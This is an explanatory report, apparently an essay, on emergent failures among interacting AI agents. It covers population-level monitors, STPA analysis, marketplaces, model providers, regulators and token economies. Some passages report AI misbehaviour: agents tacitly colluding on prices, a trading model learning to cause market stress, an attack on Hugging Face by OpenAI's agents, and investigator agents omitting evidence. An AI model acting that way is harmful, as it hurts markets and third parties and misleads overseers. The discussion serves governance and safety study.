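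A rule written for the last failure may not fit the next one. If the supplier caps orders, the agents may rush to a second supplier that has no cap, or order three parts every day in case another port closes. Ray argues that once a control changes what an agent does next, records of how the agent behaved without it may not show how well the control will work. A supplier that tested its cap on last year's orders would see those orders shrink to three parts, but would miss any new orders the agents might place in response.

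The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of agents. Twenty kinds of agent can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Adding one more kind creates 20 new pairs and 190 new groups of three. Most of these combinations will be harmless, but nobody can know which without testing them or a good theory of how they behave.

Testing agents together before release would shorten the delay. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for long simulations with many agents, warns that a model certified as safe on its own may behave unsafely among models from other vendors. It recommends testing models in representative mixtures. But the mixture changes whenever a vendor releases a new model, which happened almost every week in 2026.

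Writing the rules also takes work. *Tether* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions against written policies, uses a benchmark policy with 24 rules and many exemptions and lists of permitted items. The paper describes writing such a policy as tedious and prone to error. To help, the system lets a user describe a bad outcome and have a language model look for either a proof that the rules prevent it or a sequence of actions that leads to it. However, the user has to think of the bad outcome first, which is the hard part with emergent failures.

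These difficulties are smaller for rules that limit the harm itself rather than its causes. A cap on total load works whether the cause is a closed port, a rumour or a software update, so the person who sets it doesn't need to predict any of them. Trading halts have the same advantage. The lag is worst for failures that nobody can define by a limit, such as a slow decline in the quality of what shopping agents buy.

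Schneider notes that a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than its owner wants, but that the stricter rule will also forbid some harmless runs. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids everything prevents every failure. A cap of three parts prevents the shortage, but it also stops a factory that needs ten because its main machine has broken down.

### Populations with an operator

Nobody owns the boundary in the case of the three hundred factories, but somebody does in many other populations. A company that runs fifty agents on one project can put them all behind a single monitor, and software for this is starting to appear. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a shared checkpoint that examines an action just before it takes effect, taking into account what other agents have already done. The operator can change the checkpoint's rules without changing the agents, which makes it quicker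 to respond to a failure. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system whose decision about one agent can depend on events that began with another. Its developers believe it is the first to check rules across agents in this way while the agents run, so few organisations can have much experience with the approach.

Someone who owns none of the agents in a population can also control it if every harmful action has to pass through something they own. For example, the supplier had no authority over the factories' agents, but every order went through its website.

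The supplier could have used this position better than by accepting or refusing each order as it arrived. Ray explains that a monitor that can hold actions and release them later can enforce some rules that an immediate yes-or-no check cannot. If the supplier had held all orders until the evening, it would have seen requests for 3,000 parts against a stock of 1,000. It could then have given every factory three parts, which would have been enough for each, and had 100 left over.

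This would have worked because all the factories needed the same number. Suppose half of them had needed one part each and the other half five, again 900 in total. Equal shares would have left 150 factories two parts short each and the other 150 with two to spare. Holding the orders makes it possible to see the total, but not to know how many parts each factory needs.

The supplier could also have filled every order by keeping 3,000 parts in the warehouse. Keeping a reserve doesn't require judging actions or setting a boundary, but it is similar to measures that security teams already take, such as keeping spare components in case one fails. This is another reason to reject the premise that a control must permit or block something.

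Some populations of agents have no central point of control. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that centralised oversight may not be possible for large systems of agents. If agents trade directly with each other through many different services, nobody can see all the orders or hold them until the evening.

Controls that evaluate each agent separately can prevent an emergent failure only by also forbidding many harmless actions. A control that monitors the whole population of agents can prevent failures that consist of crossing a definite limit, if someone has set the limit and has the power to enforce it. A monitor that can only observe agents and halt them cannot fully guarantee efficiency or the absence of collusion, although tests on copies of the agents can provide some evidence about both.

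### Whether every emergent failure is a security matter

Part of the disagreement is about what "security" means. Availability is one of the three classic goals of security, and NIST lists structural failures among the dangers that its controls address. Someone could therefore argue that a shortage of parts is a security failure, because it is a loss of availability with a structural cause, and that whatever prevents it is a security control.

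The research literature offers some support for this broad reading. Schneider defines a security policy as a rule against system behaviour that someone considers unacceptable, for whatever reason, and comments that there is no harm in using the term broadly. Under this definition, a rule against unfair allocation is a security policy, and so is a rule against collusion, even if no monitor can enforce it.

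However, Schneider chose a broad definition because he wanted to prove mathematically that some policies are unenforceable, and the proof would have meant little if his definition had excluded them. An organisation that divides work between departments needs a narrower definition, such as NIST's, which leaves out the supplier's empty shelves. If availability covered those, every shortage would be a security incident and every sales policy would be a security control. Price collusion would still fall outside the definition, because customers who pay too much haven't lost access to anything and all the records are accurate.

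The word "emergent" also causes confusion. Nguyen and colleagues write that when agents share memory and pass permissions to each other, the parts of a system open to attack become "behavioral and emergent rather than structural and bounded". Their examples include poisoned memories and malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. These threats arise from interaction, but each has an attacker, so they are not emergent failures in the sense used for the factories. A security team could cover all of them and reasonably report that it had dealt with emergent risks, even though its purchasing agents could still join a rush on stock.

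Calling an emergent failure a security problem can affect how much funding it gets. US federal agencies must apply NIST's controls, so a problem labelled as security there has a claim on money and staff that an ordinary operational problem may not have. In a company, the label could have the opposite effect. A security team with limited funds will probably rank a shortage that harms other firms below an attack that harms its own, and the sales or purchasing department may assume that security is handling the shortage. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of defence: market design, the safety of individual agents, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. A security budget would normally pay for parts of the middle two.

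The label also affects who works on the problem. Security engineers know how to build a monitor that agents can't bypass, which any cap on a population needs. They are less likely to know what the cap should be, or how to tell collusion from a rise in costs. Hammond and colleagues recommend drawing on other fields for such questions, including the study of complex adaptive systems and the regulation of financial markets. The supplier could sensibly have its sales staff decide how to share out scarce parts, and its security staff stop customers from getting around that decision by opening second accounts.

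Responsibility is the hardest of these issues. When a company treats an event as a security incident, its investigators look for a breach or a failed control, and then for the person in charge of it. After the parts shortage, every factory could investigate, correctly find neither, and close the case. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this the "problem of many hands". Hammond and colleagues write that researchers still have to settle who is morally responsible and legally liable for harms that no single AI system caused. Calling the shortage a security failure would not answer that question, because the factories would still disagree about whose security had failed.

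## Who could control a population of agents

Deciding whose security failed in the parts shortage requires first working out who could have prevented it. For risks that come from interaction, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Safety engineers developed STPA for complex systems such as aircraft and use it to look for accidents in which no component fails.

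Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) includes an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as every car on a ferry does. The devices disabled the rental cars, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could remove the cars. Each device had worked as designed, so the security control itself caused the failure.

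### STPA on three purchasing agents

Suppose a marketplace has 100 machine parts for sale this week, and firms A, B and C need 30 each. Each firm's agent buys its 30 parts and then checks the remaining stock. If fewer than 50 parts are left, it buys another 30 as a reserve. A buys first and leaves 70. B buys 30, sees that 40 are left, and buys 30 more. C finds only 10 parts and ends up 20 short.

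A tester who ran only one agent would never see the reserve rule take effect. With two agents, the second would buy a reserve, but nobody would go short until a third agent was added.

STPA begins with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Here, the losses might be a firm stopping production for lack of parts and a competitor learning a firm's production plans. The analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. In this market, the hazard is that fewer parts remain on sale than the firms still need this week, which leads to a loss if no other supplier can deliver in time.

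Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the remaining stock must always cover the remaining need. B's first purchase meets it because 40 parts are left and C needs 30, but B's reserve order violates it.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who can direct what and what information comes back. Each firm's purchasing manager sets its agent's rules and sees its orders. The three agents work in parallel, sending orders to the marketplace and reading the stock figure. The marketplace's software accepts or refuses each order and releases the goods. Every controller, whether a person or a program, has a process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls. The process model of B's agent correctly shows 40 parts left but contains nothing about C.

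The third step is to find unsafe control actions. According to Leveson and Thomas, an action can be unsafe in four ways: a controller fails to take it when necessary, takes it when it is harmful, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. In this market, for example, it is unsafe for B's agent to place a reserve order before C has bought the parts it needs this week. The same order would be harmless afterward. A permission such as "may order up to 60 parts a week" leaves out that context.

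Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios to explain why an unsafe action might happen. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, received an unsafe instruction or held a false belief. In this scenario, B's agent sees 40 parts and concludes that parts are scarce. It can't learn that C still needs 30, because nobody has built a channel to tell it. It places the order, and C's production stops.

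The security extension, STPA-Sec, keeps these steps and also asks how an adversary could cause the same loss. For example, an attacker might make the marketplace display 40 parts regardless of the real stock. A would then buy a reserve too, B would take the rest, and C would get nothing. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) argues that security teams should focus less on the threat that triggers a loss and more on the structure that left the system vulnerable. A conventional threat model for B's agent would probably include a forged stock figure but would have no reason to include a true one, whereas STPA-Sec covers both with the same constraint.

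Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause those methods found and many others, at lower cost. Leveson also created the accident model behind STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. STPA's advantage is still easy to see in the case of the three firms, because an analysis that looked only for failed components would find none.

### No controller with both the information and the power

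To enforce the constraint, a controller would have to know that C still needs 30 parts and be able to stop B from buying them.

| Controller | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's purchasing manager | Its own firm's needs | Its own agent's rules |
| A firm's agent | Its instructions and the stock figure | Its own next order |
| The marketplace | The stock and every order, but no firm's needs | Which orders take effect, and when |

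C's manager knows what C needs but has no authority over B. The marketplace can refuse B's order but can't tell whether the parts would otherwise go to a firm that needs them. Leveson and Thomas mention both problems among the flaws that a control diagram can make obvious: some controllers act without the feedback they need, and others get feedback they can't act on.

The firms could report their needs to the marketplace, but a firm that exaggerates could leave the others short. Suppose B claims to need 60 parts, and the marketplace divides the stock in proportion to the claims. B gets 50 parts, while A and C get 25 each, five fewer than they need, although there was enough for everyone. Reporting also makes the second loss more likely, because the marketplace now holds three competitors' production plans.

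Air traffic control, which Leveson uses to explain the theory behind STPA, is easier than controlling a population of agents. Controllers know where the aircraft are and have authority over their routes, so they can give one flight a slower route to improve traffic overall. An airline that lied about an aircraft's position would endanger its own passengers, whereas B endangers only C.

Whether an analysis finds the hazard also depends on who carries it out. Leveson and Thomas's handbook advises analysts to draw the system boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. If B follows this advice, it will include its own agent and leave out C's factory. B's production never stops, so B could complete the analysis correctly and find nothing wrong. The handbook allows B to count losses to other people, but B has little reason to do so. The marketplace would be more likely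 to find the hazard, because its boundary includes the orders and the stock.

*Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory* (Axelsson, 2020) reports similar difficulties in applying Leveson's approach to transport systems with several independent owners. Axelsson found the approach useful, particularly because it exposes conflicts between losses. But owners were often reluctant to share details for commercial reasons, so analysts had to guess or wait until the design was harder to change.

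He also criticises the method for assuming that the control diagram stays the same, when systems join and leave. A marketplace with three hundred agents would need a new diagram almost every day, or software that could redraw it. Because the method discourages estimating probabilities, analysts who find hundreds of hazards have no systematic way to decide which to address first.

Axelsson proposes fixing missing control by giving an existing participant more responsibilities, adding a new controller between the participants, or changing their incentives. Incentives matter because independent owners may put their own benefit ahead of the shared goal even when they have all the information they need.

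### Applications to AI, and the Fraunhofer diagrams

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to systems built on language models. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) combines it with information flow control, a technique that tracks where data come from and stops them from going where they shouldn't. In the paper's vision for future agents, developers would use STPA to find the hazards in an agent's use of tools and then enforce the resulting constraints in software.

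*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps people do safety analyses. The controllers in the diagram include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its validation errors. One team could fix either problem. These papers are evidence that STPA can handle language models as components, but they don't test it on agents whose owners compete.

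*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, by Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, starts from the whole population of agents and examines harm that could affect a large part of society. The Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin published the study, which is dated 19 December 2025. It introduces Agentology, a graphical language for drawing systems of interacting agents. One type of diagram shows structure, and another shows how a process develops over time, according to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*. The second type could help with Axelsson's complaint about static diagrams.

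The researchers worked through two scenarios. In an electricity grid with agents at household, regional, national and international levels, trading agents follow each other into the same trades, tacitly collude, make prices chaotic or develop their own ways of communicating. In a welfare system, separate assessments of the same people feed into each other until they function as a lasting social score, although nobody decided to introduce one. Help Net Security also lists patterns that recur across systems, such as information getting worse as agents learn from each other's output, and small groups of agents gaining influence over many others.

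These scenarios are carefully constructed possibilities and can't show how likely any of them is. Darius and colleagues describe their study as the first to look closely at system-level risks of interacting AI, but acknowledge that it overlaps significantly with Hammond and colleagues' classification. It mainly adds a focus on society-wide consequences and a few new risks, including those from agents that exit a system. The trading firms that withdrew during the Flash Crash would be an example.

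The grid's operator can also check whether supply meets demand across the entire population by reading a single number, the grid's frequency, which falls whenever demand exceeds supply. When it falls, the operator can order power stations to produce more or, as a last resort, disconnect some customers. The parts marketplace has no equivalent measure of what its customers still need. Even on the grid, the operator can't detect collusion from frequency, because a cartel can keep supply and demand balanced at a high price.

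### Four candidates

Besides the individual owner, four kinds of organisation could control a large part of a population of agents.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can stop | What it gains by acting | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a fleet | Its own agents' actions | Any of its own agents | Less harm to itself | It ignores harm to others, or its fleet dominates a market |
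| Marketplace or protocol registry | Orders or identities that pass through it | An order, or an agent's access | Customers' trust | Its failure stops everyone, or it excludes agents unfairly |
| Model provider | What agents send to models on its servers | Access to its models | A better reputation | It spies on customers, or one bad update affects them all |
| Public regulator | Whatever the law requires firms to report | Any firm within its jurisdiction | It fulfils its legal duty | It acts too late, or governments misuse the data |

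The fleet operator has the strongest authority, but it is useful only if the operator knows what its agents are doing. The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how hard that can be to establish. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), investigators had to review 1.2 million cache entries and roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The AI agents that helped them repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were overconfident. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, so even independent investigators depended on the operator's records.

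The number of agents an owner has affects the owner's incentives. In the earlier example of a commons with ten agents, taking a unit was worth 10 to the taker but reduced every agent's payoff by 2, including the taker's. An owner with k of the agents therefore gains 10 − 2k from each unit its agents take. With one agent the gain is 8, with five it is zero, and with six the owner loses 2. Self-interest alone would therefore lead an owner of six agents to forbid them all to take a unit.

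If the other four agents have separate owners, they would still take their units. Each of the four would end up with 2 and each of the six abstainers would lose 8, so the population would lose 40 in total instead of 100. Concentrated ownership therefore reduces this kind of conflict, but an owner of six out of ten purchasing agents could also use its size to force suppliers' prices down or keep competitors out.

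### Marketplaces and registries

A marketplace can see many owners' orders and stop them before they take effect, but it doesn't always profit from preventing a shortage. In the three-firm example, it would sell 90 parts if every firm bought only what it needed, but it sells all 100 when B builds up a reserve. With a fee of £1 per part, the shortage earns it an extra £10. It has a reason to intervene only if C might leave, since C's normal purchases bring in £30 a week.

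Competition between marketplaces makes this harder. If one marketplace delays reserve orders and another fills them immediately, agents in a hurry will use the faster one. US stock exchanges avoid this problem by halting trading together, but online marketplaces have no such arrangement.

A protocol registry lists the agents that may connect to a service or to each other. It can cover many marketplaces, but it normally records who the agents are, not how much they buy. The registry operator's main power is to remove an agent from the list. Removal is a poor remedy for an emergent failure, and it can be unfair even when some agents have broken a rule.

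Suppose a registry lists 100,000 agents, of which 100 are harmful. Its screening catches 95% of the harmful agents but wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the registry removed every flagged agent, it would remove 95 harmful agents and 999 harmless ones. If thousands of companies relied on the registry, the owners of those harmless agents could lose most of their business at once. A registry should therefore have an appeals process, and restricting a flagged agent would be safer than removing it immediately.

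The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend scoring agents for reputation and trust, and lowering an agent's score when it behaves abnormally. Inside one company, a mistaken score is easy to correct. If many registries copied each other's scores, a mistake could spread to all of them, much like the unplanned social score in the Fraunhofer scenario. Small firms and individuals would be worst off, because they may have only one agent and no other way into the market.

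### Model providers

A model provider can see patterns that no single customer can. If thousands of purchasing agents with different owners run on its servers and all start asking about the same part, the provider could in principle notice before any marketplace does. It could also change how all those agents behave.

For example, it could train them to wait a random time before responding to an alert. If agents spread their requests evenly over ten minutes instead of one, the load falls to a tenth. Network engineers already use random delays to keep computers from all retrying at the same time. The delay would protect the supplier's website, but it wouldn't produce any more parts, so the shortage would still happen, only more slowly.

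The provider can't see agents that run on a competitor's model or copies of an openly available model that customers run on their own servers. Some business customers also have contracts under which the provider doesn't keep their data. A provider that closed these gaps would hold a very large amount of commercial information about firms that compete with each other and possibly with the provider.

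Intervening could even create the problem the provider was trying to prevent. Suppose a provider sees that two customers' pricing agents are in a price war and adjusts the model to make both less aggressive. The conflict ends, but prices rise, and the provider has organised what competition lawyers call a hub-and-spoke cartel. A provider can safely slow its customers' agents or ask them to check their instructions, but it shouldn't use one customer's private information to decide what a competitor's agent does.

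A provider's control also grows with its market share, and so does the harm its mistakes can cause. If 80% of agents ran on one model, a single update could calm a rush across most of the market, but a flawed update could just as easily start one.

### Public regulators

A regulator could control a population of agents without owning them or the marketplace, because the law can require firms to report to it and obey it. US financial regulators had this authority in 2010, but they still took almost five months to publish their findings on the Flash Crash, partly because the exchanges kept separate records.

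In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records each order for US shares and options from the broker that receives it to the final trade or cancellation. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, ten years after the crash. It is probably the closest existing example of a record that covers a whole population of trading programs with different owners. It helps with investigations after a crash, but exchanges still have to stop a crash as it happens.

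The database also shows the danger of surveillance. Critics objected to storing information about millions of investors in one place, and in February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. A similar record of AI agents' purchases could reveal a company's plans or a person's illnesses. Regulators would often need only totals, such as the number of parts all agents have on order, and could leave the individual records with the marketplaces.

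Financial authorities have started to consider AI trading specifically. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely. The model could do this without a trader's instruction, and each trade might be lawful on its own.

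Financial authorities know about the risk but are still some way from being able to measure it. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported that most of its members were at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI and lacked common definitions and comparable data. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's financial authorities for waiting to see what happened, and recommended stress tests designed for AI.

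A stress test of this kind could bring the most useful part of joint testing to firms that would never test together voluntarily. A regulator could give every firm the same imaginary price fall, collect their agents' responses and add them up. If the combined sales would push prices down further, the regulator could give the firms the new prices in a second round, to capture the feedback loop that the first round alone would miss. The regulator could also keep each firm's strategy secret from the others, which no firm could guarantee if it ran the test itself.

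Regulators sometimes have power over model providers as well. Since January 2025, UK financial regulators have been able to set requirements for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. They could use these requirements to control a model that many banks use, without having to take it over. But regulators' powers usually apply only within their own country, while a factory's agent can order from a marketplace in another country within seconds. Most markets for ordinary goods also have no regulator that monitors orders as they arrive.

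### Shared infrastructure for agents

Some researchers propose infrastructure that would let several of these organisations share the work. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues argue for technical systems and protocols outside the agents that would link actions to whoever is responsible, shape how agents interact, and help detect and reverse harm. Their suggestions include agent identities, commitment devices, incident reports and rollbacks.

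Identities would help the marketplace in the example to apply a limit to each firm, but they wouldn't show it what C needs.

A commitment device makes a promise costly to break. Suppose each firm deposits £600 and promises to buy no more than 33 parts before Friday. If a reserve is worth £500 to B, B gains nothing on average by breaking the promise when it has at least a five-in-six chance of losing its deposit. A marketplace that monitors every order can make that loss nearly certain, but the chance may be far lower if B can buy elsewhere unseen. Firms would also need legal advice before signing, because an agreement between competing buyers to limit their purchases can break competition law.

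A rollback could cancel B's reserve order and return 30 parts to the market. C could then buy the 20 it still needed. The rollback would have to happen before the parts left the warehouse, and the marketplace would need a rule that allowed it to cancel a valid order. Publishing that rule in advance would help avoid the kind of uncertainty that surrounded the cancelled trades after the Flash Crash.

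Incident reports would work best after repeated shortages. Only C would have something to report, because nothing went wrong for A and B. An investigator would need all three firms' records to see the pattern, but a scheme that relied on voluntary reports from the injured firm would collect only C's.

### Economies designed for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomasev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify agent economies by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. They expect that, without intervention, a large agent economy will arise spontaneously and be closely connected to the human one. They suggest, among other things, giving agents equal budgets of a special currency and letting them bid for resources in auctions.

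A simple version of this idea would help the three firms. The marketplace could give each firm 33 tokens a week and require one token for every part. If firms couldn't transfer tokens, this would be an ordinary cap of 33 parts per firm, and it would fail when needs differ. For example, if A and C need 20 parts each and B needs 50, the total is still 90, but B would be 17 parts short.

If firms can trade tokens, B can get 17 from A and C, which each have 13 to spare. Every firm then has enough parts, and no firm has to tell the marketplace what it needs. Trading solves the problem that STPA exposed, because each firm acts on its own information and the token limit controls the total. B also has to give something up for extra tokens, so it has less reason to exaggerate its needs.

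The result depends on what firms can exchange for tokens. If they can sell tokens for money, the richest firm could buy most of them and leave the others short. If they can only swap this week's tokens for next week's, money matters less, but a firm that faces an emergency every week will soon run out. The number of tokens also has to match the stock. If three firms had 40 tokens each, there would be 120 tokens for 100 parts, and a rush could leave a firm short again.

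*Distributional AGI Safety*, by some of the same researchers, proposes keeping agents' transactions inside sealed or partly sealed markets, with audits and reputation systems. This could work well for agents that trade computing time or data with each other, since an operator could stop the market before a price war affected anyone outside. It suits machine parts less well, because a factory needs real parts delivered and a completely sealed market couldn't deliver them.

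These controls are most advanced in finance. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, clearing houses collect deposits from the firms that trade through them, and the Consolidated Audit Trail records orders across the US market. For AI agents in general, methods of identifying agents have developed fastest. Google released its Agent2Agent protocol, in which an agent publishes a description of what it can do, in April 2025. In October 2025, Visa introduced a protocol that helps shops recognise agents that buy on a customer's behalf.

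Token economies and commitment devices for agents with different owners are still mostly found in research papers and experiments. The identity protocols can help a marketplace identify which agent placed each order and for whom, but someone would still have to add up the orders, find out what the firms need, and have permission to delay B's reserve.
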